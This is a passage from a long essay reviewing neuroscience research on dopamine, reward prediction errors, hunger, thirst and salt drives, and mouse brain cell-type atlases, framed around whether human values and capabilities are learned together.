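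Biologists have a reasonable idea of where this could happen. According to *Striatal and Tegmental Neurons Code Critical Signals for Temporal-Difference Learning*, a study of domestic chicks, researchers have located the actor-critic method in the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum. They assign the critic's role to dopamine neurons and striatal neurons working together. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* explains how dopamine could train an action. An unexpected reward releases dopamine into the striatum, where it strengthens the inputs that were active just before. If those inputs carried the sight of the lever, seeing it again will more easily trigger the same movement.

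Training the critic and the actor with one reward signal is the most exact sense in which a brain might build valuing and skill together. But the critic learns only an estimate of value, not something a person lastingly cares about. The actor learns only which movement to make, which leaves out most of what an animal perceives and knows.

The blocking experiment doesn't show that dopamine trains both parts, either. Steinberg and colleagues measured learning by how long rats stayed at the port. The rats would stay longer whether they had learned to expect sugar after the light or the light had come to trigger a trip to the port directly.

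### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

In 1997, Schultz and colleagues already doubted that a single number would be enough outside simple tasks. An animal that knows only that an outcome was better than predicted, not what the outcome was, might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. They suspected that other parts of the brain handled these details. More recent experiments suggest that dopamine neurons also differ quite a lot from one another.

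In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) borrowed the idea of distributional reinforcement learning from AI. In this method, a system learns many predictions of the same reward, some optimistic and some pessimistic, by giving good and bad surprises different weights.

If a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a unit that weights good and bad surprises equally will settle on a prediction of 0.5, the average. If another unit gives good surprises three times the weight of bad ones, its prediction V stops changing when 3(1 − V) = V, so it settles at 0.75. A unit with the opposite weights settles at 0.25. A reward of 0.5 is then a bad surprise for the unit predicting 0.75 and a good surprise for the unit predicting 0.25. Together, many units with different weights record the whole spread of possible rewards.

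The researchers looked for this in mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. If all dopamine neurons shared a single prediction, they should all switch from dips to bursts at about the same amount, but when the mice got 5 microlitres, 13 of the 40 neurons fired significantly above their resting rate and 10 fired significantly below it. This wasn't just a difference between animals, because the same split appeared within the mouse that supplied the most neurons, with 6 of 16 above and 5 below.

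In another task, different smells signaled to the mice a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a reward. Of 31 neurons, 10 had significantly optimistic responses to the 50% smell and 9 had significantly pessimistic ones. Chance alone would produce about 3 of either kind. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports similar variety among single neurons in the primate anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain.

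These results make the signal more complicated, but they barely weaken the case for a simple learning rule. Every neuron could still compute reward minus prediction, with neurons differing only in how strongly they respond to good surprises relative to bad ones.

Dopamine neurons also differ in what they respond to before the reward arrives. In recordings from mice doing a complex task, different neurons followed different features of the task, but they behaved more alike when the reward came. The Transmitter reports that the neuroscientist Ben Engelhard brought these confusing recordings to Nathaniel Daw, who models decision-making, and that Daw's best advice at the time was to fit them to the standard model.

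*Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* describes one proposed explanation, the feature-specific model. In this model, each neuron calculates a prediction error but receives only some of the features the brain uses to predict reward. One neuron's error might depend on what the animal sees to its left, and another's on how fast the animal is running. The neurons' pooled response would be close to the classic prediction error, though a single neuron could seem to have little to do with reward. *Pre-existing visual responses* reports a dopamine signal for particular visual features that fits this model, but the signal might come from the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain, instead of the circuit the model assumes.

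### Errors that aren't about reward

Other findings are harder to explain as errors in predicting how much reward is coming. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors* (Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recorded dopamine neurons in rats while changing either the number or the flavour of the drops the rats expected. The neurons responded to extra drops, as the classic theory predicts, but also to a change of flavour. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another. Dopamine tracked errors in predicting these cues, even though the cues had no value to the rats at that stage.

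*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports a similar result from three experiments in which researchers stimulated rats' dopamine neurons during learning, with and without reward. The rats learned to connect the earlier cues with whatever came next, even another neutral cue, but the earlier cues didn't become valuable in themselves. If the same is true of the blocking experiment, dopamine helped the rats there learn a fact about their box, that the light meant sugar.

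This would partly support and partly weaken the claim that values and capabilities are intertwined. The same dopamine signal would train knowledge as well as value estimates and actions. But an animal could then use dopamine to learn how the world works without coming to want anything new.

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) reported an even clearer departure from the classic theory in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*. They taught mice to go to a port on one side after mostly low tones and to the other side after mostly high ones. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its back end, rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded side of its brain, but barely responded to the reward.

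The researchers think this signal is an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly that action was predicted. If the prediction that a mouse will go left after a low tone is 50% and it goes left, the error is 0.5. Once it always goes left after low tones, the error is 0. The dopamine signal did shrink as the mice learned. It grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, because the mice were now making a familiar movement in an unfamiliar situation. Giving larger or smaller rewards than the mice expected did not significantly change the signal.

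An error like this strengthens whatever the animal has just done, whether or not it was rewarded. When the experimenters boosted dopamine in the tail of the striatum as mice made a choice, the mice became more likely to repeat that choice after similar sounds. They showed no sign of liking or disliking the stimulation. Mice without the dopamine neurons that supply the tail of the striatum learned more slowly and never became as good at the task.

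Repeating actions isn't enough to learn which one is right. In the researchers' computer model, a learner with only action prediction errors kept choosing at random. An actor-critic learner with only reward prediction errors mastered the task, and a learner with both mastered it faster. In real mice, control of the skill seems to shift to the tail of the striatum as they improve. Switching off neurons there had little effect early in training, but consistently affected choices once mice were right more than about 65% of the time.

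Reward may build a skill that the brain then stores in a form that no longer depends on reward. Values and skills would then be intertwined during learning but partly separate afterwards, just as the engineer's agent keeps pressing the lever after someone deletes its value estimate.

There are two reasons for caution. The same region also responds to threats such as loud sounds and puffs of air, and nobody knows yet how the two signals fit together. The researchers also excluded eight mice whose recordings responded to reward, because earlier studies hadn't seen such responses in the tail. They examined six of those brains to confirm that the fibres had missed their target, but the exclusion still makes the absence of reward responses somewhat weaker evidence.

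### Working backwards from the reward

In a rival theory, animals don't use a prediction error. They start from a reward and look back for its cause. If a light came on before nine of the last ten drops of juice, it might be the cause. But if the light is on nine-tenths of the time anyway, the pattern is no evidence that it causes the juice. An animal that knows how often the light comes before juice, and how common each is, can use Bayes' rule to predict how likely juice is after the light.

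*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* compared the two theories in eight tests. According to a summary of the work, the results went against the temporal-difference account and fitted the backward-looking model in every test and every animal. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains that in this backward-looking model, called ANCCR, dopamine carries a signal about causes. In the model, memories of earlier events also fade more slowly when rewards are further apart.

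That last feature matters because of a surprising result about how fast animals learn. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that animals learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, in proportion to the gap, so they learn about ten times as much from each reward if the gap is ten times longer. The total time needed for learning stayed the same even when the number of experiences varied twenty-fold. In the worked example, by contrast, the learning rate was 0.2 however long the rat waited between pellets, so the rat always learned more from twenty pellets than from one. One could add scaling with the gap to the temporal-difference rule to fit the data, but the backward-looking theory gives a reason for it.

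Defenders of prediction error can cite an experiment by Qian and colleagues (a different group from the one that mapped the fetal cortex). Animals that have learned to connect a cue with a reward respond less to the cue if extra rewards start to arrive without it. The experiment found that this drop is larger when the extra rewards come unannounced than when another cue announces them. According to the classic theory, unannounced rewards lead animals to expect more reward whenever they are in the experimental box, so the original cue adds less to that expectation. When a second cue announces the extra rewards, the animals connect them with that cue instead. A theory in which animals learn only by looking back from rewards to what preceded them should apparently predict the same drop in both cases.

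*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* calls this conclusion premature because animals may come to treat two cues for the same reward as partly interchangeable. Every announced reward would then still follow a cue of some sort, which would protect the original connection. This is plausible, but it adds an assumption that the experiment wasn't designed to test.

The dispute is still open, and the original prediction-error theory has changed since it began. In *Explaining Dopamine through Prediction Errors and Beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) admit that the theory's original form is "probably too simple". They say it fails to explain why dopamine ramps up as animals get closer to a reward, responds to sights and movements, and influences which action an animal chooses. They want to revise the idea of prediction error, not abandon it. Both camps agree that dopamine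 is important for learning about rewards. If the backward-looking theory is right, though, dopamine's main function is to teach animals what causes what, and we would have to give up the simple picture of one error training both an actor and a critic.

### What counts as reward?

Prediction-error learning seems very general. Monkeys use it to learn about juice and rats to learn about sugar water, and it may have evolved long before either animal. *Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning* (Terao and Mizunami, 2017) found blocking in crickets that learned to connect a smell with salt water, which crickets avoid. The same researchers had already found it with a water reward. Their work suggests that dopamine neurons carry the error for the unpleasant outcome, and that neurons releasing another chemical, octopamine, carry it for the pleasant one. Even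 where the error isn't about reward, as in the tail of the mouse striatum, the brain does a similar calculation, subtracting what it predicted from what happened.

But crickets and monkeys want very different things, so a learning rule they share can't explain the difference in their values.

The equation for δ takes the reward, r, as an input. Schultz and colleagues list what a nervous system would need to compute the error, and the first item is access to a measure of reward. They note that the designers' goals determine what counts as reward in an engineered system. In an animal, other circuits have to determine this.

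Experimenters can bypass these circuits. Schultz and colleagues cite studies in which rats pressed a bar to stimulate their own brains along pathways connected with dopamine neurons, and often chose this over food and sex. The rats became good at getting something that didn't help them survive, as one would expect if the learning works on whatever signal it receives.

The rival theory needs the same input, because an animal that works backwards from rewards must already be able to tell that a drop of juice is a reward and a flash of light is not.

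The commenter's phrase "about as simple and general as we could have gotten" therefore fits the learning rule fairly well, but it may not fit the reward function. The equation represents reward with a single letter, and would do so even if building the circuits that compute reward took thousands of genes.

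## How does a bodily need become a goal?

Hunger is a good place to look for the circuits that supply r, because interest in obesity has made it one of the most thoroughly studied drives. Much of the research concerns AgRP neurons, a group of cells in a small part of the hypothalamus. They are named after agouti-related protein, one of the chemicals they release.

Steven Byrnes describes their connections in *Re SMTM*, a reply to a series of essays on psychology by the blog SlimeMoldTimeMold. An empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, which excites the neurons. A full gut releases peptide YY and fat cells release leptin, and both hormones inhibit them. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* adds that the neurons also respond to low glucose. So the neurons combine information about the last meal and the body's stored fat.

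When experimenters switch the neurons on, a mouse that is already full eats voraciously, and when they silence them, mice stop eating. The neurons also affect the body directly, for example by reducing the heat it produces, which saves energy. Byrnes distinguishes such reflexes from motivation. A reflex needs no knowledge of the world, but getting a meal usually does, so the learning subsystem has to work out how to find food.

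Hunger doesn't depend entirely on these cells, though. *Hunger and Satiety* reports that adult mice starve to death if they lose their AgRP neurons, but mice that lose them soon after birth eat almost normally. A young brain can apparently develop another way to control feeding.

### Off before the first bite

Until about 2015, researchers thought that AgRP neurons tracked the slow rise and fall of hormones and nutrients in the blood. If so, the neurons' activity should drop gradually, and only after a hungry mouse has eaten.

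Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, tested this by giving the neurons a protein that glows more brightly when they are active and measuring the glow through an optical fibre. When they gave a food pellet to mice that had fasted overnight, the glow fell by 37% on average, mostly within the first minute. About 96% of the drop came before the mice took a bite. A rubber stopper of similar size had little effect.

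The drop was larger for peanut butter, at 54%, and peanut butter also lowered the signal in mice that had just eaten and no longer responded to ordinary pellets. Peanut butter inside a container that the mice couldn't open lowered the signal too, though by less. Mice showed the drop in their first test, so they didn't need any training in the box. They also responded to chocolate, which they had never encountered before, but they responded faster after a few trials, which suggests that learning helps.

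The glow measures firing only indirectly. But *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* recorded the electrical activity of single cells and also found a large fall in an AgRP neuron's firing during a meal.

The early drop is like a provisional estimate of the coming meal, and it fades if the mouse doesn't get to eat. Smell contributes to this drop. *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety* (2025) describes a circuit through which the smell of food reduces appetite before a meal. Zachary Knight, who led the 2015 work, concluded that AgRP neurons mainly control the search for food. He told UCSF (2015), his university, that drugs targeting these neurons might affect "the decision to go to the grocery store" more than the next bite.

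### Is hunger a punishment?

Betley and colleagues found in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015) that mice avoided having their AgRP neurons switched on. The mice also came to prefer flavours and places they had experienced while the experimenters suppressed these neurons. Betley and colleagues concluded that the neurons' activity is an unpleasant signal, and that a hungry animal learns to seek out whatever reduces it.

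An early drop would make this kind of learning much easier. If relief came only after digestion, the animal would struggle to connect it with the smell or the corner of the box that had led to food.

*Appetite controlled by a cholecystokinin nucleus of the solitary tract* provides some support. The experimenters used light to activate a pathway that normally reduces appetite. Hungry mice with no food preferred the part of the box where this happened, whereas well-fed mice showed no preference.

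But mice don't learn to press a lever that turns off the AgRP signal, which they should if the signal is unpleasant. Betley and colleagues tested this, as did Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*. The 2016 experiments also addressed why a mouse keeps eating if its hunger neurons go quiet before the meal starts.

The experimenters switched the neurons on for an hour in well-fed mice with no food around, then switched them off and brought in food. The mice ate nearly as much as they would have after a night of fasting. One minute of stimulation raised the amount they ate from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and longer stimulation kept most of its effect even when the food was delayed by half an hour. The mice also worked hard for food, pressing the lever that delivered it 223 times on average and a lever that did nothing 28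 times. A follow-up from the same laboratory, *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* (Chen, Essner and colleagues, 2019), attributes the lasting effect to neuropeptide Y, another chemical that AgRP neurons release.

The 2016 paper argues that activity in AgRP neurons makes food eaten afterwards more rewarding. When the experimenters stimulated the neurons before giving mice the less popular of two flavoured gels, the mice came to prefer that gel. Mice also pressed a lever to switch the neurons on, but only if they had first learned to do this while food was available.

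*Obesity*, a 2021 review, calls the dispute unsettled and suggests that the answer may depend on whether food is available. This seems quite likely, since people often don't mind being hungry when dinner is nearly ready but do when there is nothing to eat.

### Thirst and salt

Thirst resembles hunger in several ways. It has its own sensors, including two small regions at the front of the brain. These regions lack the barrier that keeps many substances out of the rest of the brain, so they can monitor the blood's water balance directly. In the 2016 experiments, mice that weren't thirsty licked a water spout about 508 times when experimenters stimulated their thirst neurons, compared with about 3 times for controls.

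Thirst also seems to be unpleasant. Betley and colleagues found that mice learned to avoid cues paired with the activation of thirst neurons. According to Neuroscience News' *Uncovering the Neurons That Drive Thirst*, Stanford researchers reached a similar conclusion and interpreted it as support for drive reduction, an old theory that animals act to get rid of uncomfortable needs.

But the lingering effect seems specific to hunger. Stimulating thirst neurons for an hour before water was available did not affect later drinking. The mice drank only if water was available while the neurons were active.

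Salt appetite differs from both because it reverses the value of a taste. Animals find very salty solutions disgusting when they have enough sodium, but seek them out when they run short. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out that laboratory animals almost never run short of sodium on their usual diet, so experimenters can give an adult rat a need it has never felt before.

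For all three needs, sensors detect a shortage and the brain responds by making the remedy more attractive, but the details differ quite a lot.

### Reward as distance closed

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn the shared plan into a formula. They give each bodily quantity, such as blood sugar, temperature or water, a set point, which is its ideal level. Drive is the distance from the set point, and reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces that distance. In the simplest case, with one need,

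D = |set point − current level|

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose a rat is 20 units short of food and eats 10 units. Its drive falls from 20 to 10, so the reward is 10. If it is only 5 units short, the same meal takes it to 5 units above the set point. Its drive is 5 before and 5 after, so the reward is 0. If it isn't short at all, the meal raises its drive from 0 to 10, so the reward is −10.

This simple version has a flaw. A rat that is 20 units short gets the same reward from 10 units of food as a rat that is 10 units short, although hungrier animals really do work harder for food. Keramati and Gutkin's full formula fixes this by raising each shortfall to a power n, adding up the results for all the needs, and taking the m-th root:

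D = (|shortfall in food|ⁿ + |shortfall in water|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

In the model, n must be larger than m, and m must be larger than 1. Let n be 3 and m be 2. For a rat that isn't thirsty, 10 units of food are then worth about 58 if it is 20 units short of food and about 32 if it is 10 units short.

The model also explains why animals should prefer rewards sooner rather than later. Without discounting later rewards, the rewards along any route add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. A rat that nearly starved and then ate its way back to health would receive as much total reward as one that had stayed well fed. Keramati and Gutkin prove that with discounting, an animal that maximises this kind of reward also minimises its discounted distance from the set points, so seeking reward and keeping the body stable become the same task.

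But dopamine neurons respond to food immediately, before it has been digested. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much a food will help. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that sent the same amount straight to their stomachs, though the water satisfied their thirst either way. The same idea explains why saccharin is rewarding. It tastes as if it contains energy, so the brain overestimates how much it will help.

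A fly study shows what part of such an estimate might look like in a brain. *From perception to valence* (2025) identifies a pair of neurons that connects sweetness detectors to dopamine neurons involved in learning. Activating the pair led flies to consume bitter things they normally refuse. Silencing it reduced the extra eating that sweetness causes, although the flies could still recognise the taste. How much they consumed still depended on how hungry or thirsty they were.

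The formula might also reconcile the two accounts of AgRP neurons. If their activity is the brain's measure of how short of food the body is, switching them on increases D, which the formula counts as a punishment. It also makes the next meal more rewarding, because eating can now reduce D by more. The formula therefore predicts that mice will avoid the stimulation and enjoy food more after it, as the two laboratories found. But it also wrongly predicts that they will press a lever to stop the stimulation, so it isn't the whole explanation.

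### What the formula leaves out

SlimeMoldTimeMold's essays treat the brain as a collection of control systems that each correct an error, much as a thermostat does. Byrnes agrees that the brain contains such systems but objects that even AgRP neurons don't fit this model neatly. They have many inputs and outputs, and it is hard to identify anything in them that compares a measurement with a set point.

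He also denies that all pleasure comes from correcting an error. Eating when hungry fits this account, but it's much less natural to describe laughing at a joke or enjoying a beautiful view as correcting a shortage. One can always invent a set point after the fact, but a theory that allows this makes no predictions. Mating and caring for young raise the same problem. A mother rat that retrieves a pup isn't obviously restoring any quantity in her own body, although some social needs may work more like hunger.

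Even for food and water, the formula assumes that genes have already built the gauges, taste detectors and connections each need requires. Keramati and Gutkin treat the set points and the two exponents as quantities that evolution can adjust.

### The lever that became attractive

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, tested how salt appetite affects what an animal has already learned. They trained rats to expect a taste about as salty as the Dead Sea whenever a metal lever appeared. The rats learned to avoid the lever. Then the experimenters made them short of sodium for the first time in their lives and showed them the lever again.

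The rats rushed to it at once, jumping on it and gnawing it. They had not yet tasted the salt in their new state, so they had only ever experienced it as disgusting.

The rats changed their behaviour without tasting the salt again, which the simple learning rule for the rat at the food lever doesn't predict. Suppose the lever's value estimate had fallen to −1, the salt is now worth 1 to the rat, and the learning rate is 0.2. Under that rule, the estimate would rise to −0.6 after the first good taste, −0.28 after the second and −0.02 after the third, and would become positive only after the fourth.

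The need also could not have simply amplified the stored value, because that value was negative and amplifying it would have made it more negative. The best explanation is that the rats had learned that this lever means salt, and their brains combined that fact with the body's current state to work out a new value. In this case, at least, the brain could change what the animal wanted without relearning what the lever meant.

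The result also shows that part of salt appetite is innate. Byrnes points out that this is usually hard to establish. If people who lack iodine turned out to prefer iodised salt, they might have an innate drive for iodine, or they might have noticed over the years that they feel better some time after eating it. The rats couldn't have learned about salt this way because they had never been short of sodium, so their genes must have supplied the link between a lack of sodium and the taste of salt. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* notes that rats also work harder for salt the first time they lack sodium.

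### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge has long argued that reward has two parts that people tend to confuse. "Liking" is the pleasure a reward gives, which researchers judge in rats from facial reactions to tastes. "Wanting", also known as incentive salience, is the pull that a reward or a cue for it exerts on behaviour. Berridge and his colleagues put "wanting" in quotation marks because they don't mean a conscious wish. A person's "wanting" can conflict with what they would say they want, as it often does in addiction.

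The pleasure of a reward and the appeal of its cues usually rise and fall together as the body's needs change. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* gives everyday examples of pleasure that depends on the body, such as warmth when we are cold and coolness when we are hot. It credits the psychologist Frederick Toates with proposing in the 1980s that the appeal of reward cues depends on bodily state in the same way.

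The salt experiment separates "wanting" from remembered "liking", because the rats pursued the lever even though all their memories of the salt were unpleasant. They may still have felt pleasure at that moment, since *A Neural Computational Model* reports that sodium need makes both salt and its learned cues more pleasant.

In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argued that dopamine drives "wanting" but is not responsible for pleasure or learning. The claim about learning looks weaker since the blocking experiment with rats and sugar water. The claim about "wanting" fits some of the results of the salt experiment. When the lever became attractive, Mike Robinson and Berridge found more activity in the region that contains many of the dopamine neurons and in some of the regions that receive their signals.

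However, *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, had no effect on rats' salt appetite, although it affected how much water they drank. Dopamine neurons responded to salt differently when the rats lacked sodium, so they received information about the need. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) argues that a model like Keramati and Gutkin's can explain such responses. But a dopamine signal can change with a need without being necessary for the behaviour that meets it, and "wanting" salt may not depend on dopamine in the same way as "wanting" water.

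### When needs conflict

An animal often has several needs at once and usually can't attend to all of them. Keramati and Gutkin's formula gives one way to choose which to meet first. Take a rat that is 10 units short of food and 20 units short of water, with the same exponents as before. Eating 10 units is worth about 5, compared with 32 when the rat wasn't thirsty, and drinking 10 units is worth about 50, so the rat should drink first. With the simple version of the formula, eating and drinking would each be worth 10, and the rat would have no reason to choose one over the other.

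The full formula therefore predicts that a strong need reduces the appeal of whatever satisfies other needs. Hunger does suppress sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

Danger also competes with hunger. In *Identification of a neurocircuit underlying regulation of feeding by stress-related emotional responses* (2019), mice that had gone 12 hours without food could eat on only one side of a box, where the experimenters activated a pathway from the hypothalamus that produces aversion. The mice stayed away from that side and didn't eat, whereas control mice went straight to the food. The researchers suggest that eating declines as aversion grows, which would make this a trade-off rather than a fixed order of priority.

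Weighing needs continuously can make an animal switch between them too often. A rat that is equally hungry and thirsty might take one bite, become slightly more thirsty than hungry, walk to the water, take one sip, and walk back again. Animals need some way to stick with what they are doing. The lingering effect of AgRP activity may help, since it keeps a mouse eating long after the original signal has stopped.

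Nobody has worked out the full mechanism, which Prescott and Jimenez-Rodriguez (2025) call "mysterious" in *Understanding the layered brain architecture for motivation*. They argue that local circuits settle some conflicts, while others involve several levels of the brain, from the brainstem to the forebrain. They also explore models based on attractors, which are stable patterns that a network tends to settle into. In such a model, a change in thirst interrupts a meal only if the change is large.

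SlimeMoldTimeMold and Byrnes also disagree about what competes. SlimeMoldTimeMold proposes that each need votes directly for actions. Byrnes thinks that needs contribute to reward, and that the brain then compares whole plans using what it has learned from past rewards. He gives the example of not drinking water now to avoid needing the toilet later. A system that only responded to a full bladder wouldn't vote against drinking, because the bladder isn't full yet. But a person who has learned how long car journeys feel can still decide not to drink.

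## How many innate drives are there, and how much circuitry do they need?

Hunger, thirst and salt appetite are innate drives, each with its own sensors and circuits. Mice also avoid pain, itching and bitter tastes, and seek warmth, sleep, mates and company. Nobody has a complete list for mice, let alone for people, partly because it's unclear where one drive ends and the next begins. Fear of snakes and fear of heights, for example, could count as one drive or two. It's easier to measure how complicated the underlying circuits are. If the generators of human values are "about as simple and general as we could have gotten", those circuits should be fairly simple too.

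### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, according to whether a part has to learn before it is useful. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts life producing more or less random output. He estimates that it makes up over 90% of the human brain by volume. The steering subsystem, basically the hypothalamus and brainstem, works without prior learning.

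Byrnes largely agrees with Cannell about the cortex, but he gives a larger role to the remaining tenth of the brain. He thinks this tenth explains why people learn to care about status and squirrels learn to bury nuts, even though their learning machinery is rather similar.

He keeps the drives out of the cortex because genes can't specify in advance which cortical neurons will end up responding to a particular thing. For example, a dark shape that grows overhead is often a swooping bird, and a mouse that had to learn this from experience might be killed first. The mouse's visual cortex may come to recognise such shapes, but genes can't connect the neurons that respond to them to an escape circuit. They can make the connection in the superior colliculus, because its layout is mostly innate. Likewise, if the sight of something is to be innately rewarding, genes have to build a detector for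 it outside the learning subsystem. A long list of drives would therefore need a lot of special-purpose circuitry.

Animals react innately to the smells of predators, bad food and potential mates, so Byrnes expects smell to have a direct route to the steering subsystem, as the other senses do. But he finds the anatomy puzzling, as he says in the title of *I'm confused about innate smell neuroanatomy*. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, supports the two-subsystem theory but calls it "far from validated in its details".

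### Many training signals

Marblestone had proposed something similar in 2016, with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording. They suggested that evolution probably built many highly specific cost functions into the brain. A cost function scores how badly a learner is doing, and the learner changes itself to lower the score. They thought these functions might train different parts of the cortex to learn what an animal needs for its particular way of life.

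Marblestone gives the example of a 2012 computer model by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman of how infants learn where other people are looking. The model starts with a detector for events in which one object makes another move. The object causing the movement is probably a hand, so the model can learn from these events what hands look like. If it can also find faces, it can learn to read the direction of someone's gaze by assuming that eyes usually point towards hands. An infant who can do this can attend to whatever its parents are attending to, which helps it imitate them.

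These steps help the infant to see something, but they don't give it a new value. So if Marblestone is right, some of the brain's innate complexity exists to build capabilities rather than to specify what people care about.

He also explains that evolution couldn't rely on a single reward for survival or reproduction, because an animal would be dead or have failed to mate before it could learn from it. Animals need rewards that arrive much sooner, for things that usually lead to survival, such as food, warmth, play and exploration. The most useful rewards depend on the species. Marblestone speculates, for example, that beavers find it rewarding to pick up sticks.

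Some evidence suggests that brains use multiple training signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the bird's memory of an older bird's song. When the bird sings to a mate instead of practising, the same circuits suppress this error signal. So a reward can depend on a learned memory and on the social situation, which makes it much more complicated than a measure of blood sugar. But 20 kinds of neuron in a fly are far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of signals that Byrnes suggests.

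### How to count cell types

Nearly every cell in a mouse carries the same genes, but each cell uses only some of them and copies those into RNA. Researchers can therefore sort neurons by their RNA. Two teams did this for the entire mouse brain and published their results in December 2023.

Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, read the RNA in about 4.4 million cell nuclei from 92 locations in the brains of 55 mice. A computer grouped nuclei with similar RNA and kept splitting the groups as long as at least three marker genes distinguished the resulting groups. This produced 4,998 clusters, 97% of them made up of neurons. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, used a different procedure on about 4 million cells and got 5,322 clusters. Researchers usually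 treat each cluster as a cell type.

Taking tissue apart destroys most of the information about where each cell was, so both teams also measured RNA in thin slices of brain. Yao and colleagues measured RNA from 500 genes in each of about 4.3 million cells, across 59 slices from one male mouse, and matched every cell to the cluster it most resembled.

Both atlases show the greatest variety of cell types deep in the brain. Langlieb and colleagues found the most types in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, which are the lower parts of the brainstem. In the other atlas, the excitatory neurons of the cortex and closely related structures form 517 clusters. Those of the midbrain and hindbrain, in a group that also includes the neurons that release serotonin and dopamine, form 1,431, even though the cortex and its related structures take up at least four times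 as much space as any other major part of the brain.

Many neuroscientists had expected the reverse. Richard Masland, for example, had estimated that the cortex alone might contain as many as 1,000 cell types. Hongkui Zeng, who helped lead the work with Yao, says in The Scientist's *A Cell-by-Cell Map of the Entire Mouse Brain* that her team had assumed the rest of the brain would resemble the cortex.

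### Two scaling laws

In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) use Byrnes's two subsystems to explain the pattern. They argue that learning regions get bigger by repeating the same few kinds of cell, and steering regions by adding new kinds. Both worked on the atlas by Langlieb and colleagues. Their paper is a February 2026 preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

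They describe this with power laws. If N is the number of neurons in a region and T is the number of types, then

T = cNᵃ

where c is a constant and a is the exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log T = log c + a log N, so on a graph with logarithmic axes the regions should fall along a straight line with slope a. If a is less than 1, types increase more slowly than neurons, and if a is greater than 1, they increase faster.

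Chen and Macosko describe the exponent as below 1 for the learning subsystem and above 1 for the steering subsystem, but they don't give values for either in their text. Suppose the exponents were 0.3 and 1.2. A learning region with ten times as many neurons as another would have about twice as many types, because 10^0.3 is about 2, while a steering region with ten times as many neurons would have about 16 times as many.

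Like Cannell, Chen and Macosko think that areas of cortex differ mainly in their input. This would help explain how the human cortex grew to twice the size of a chimpanzee's in only about six million years, since evolution could make more copies of an existing design. But in the steering subsystem, each job has its own inputs, outputs and timing. Chen and Macosko compare it to what programmers call business logic, such as the part of a tax program that handles exemptions, where somebody has to write the code for each exemption because no general principle generates them.

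This fits Byrnes's theory very well, but it isn't independent support. Chen and Macosko thank him for inspiring the subsystem concept and helping them as they wrote the paper. The cell counts are better evidence, because the two teams built their atlases as a general resource for neuroscience.

The scaling laws compare regions within a mouse brain, so they don't directly show how a region changes as it evolves. A steep line means that large steering regions contain more cell types than small ones, not that they grew large by adding types. Some increase is also almost inevitable, because the brainstem consists of many small clumps of neurons, called nuclei, which often have their own cell types. If every nucleus had the same number of neurons and its own set of types, a region with ten times as many neurons would have ten times as many types. The exponent would then be 1, and only the excess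 over 1 would need further explanation.

### How different are the types?

The results from Yao and colleagues also complicate the contrast between a simple cortex and a complex brainstem. The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain have many cell types that are quite similar to one another, while the cortex has fewer types that differ more. A single area of cortex also contains more types than many individual nuclei in the hypothalamus and brainstem. So any one part of the cortex has a fairly rich set of cell types, which repeats with modest variations over a large area.

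The number of cell types depends on how finely researchers divide them. Yao and colleagues also grouped their clusters into 338 broader subclasses. At that level, the excitatory group for the cortex and related structures has 38 subclasses, and the corresponding group for the midbrain and hindbrain has 84. The deep structures are still more varied, but the ratio falls from about 2.8 at the finest level to about 2.2.

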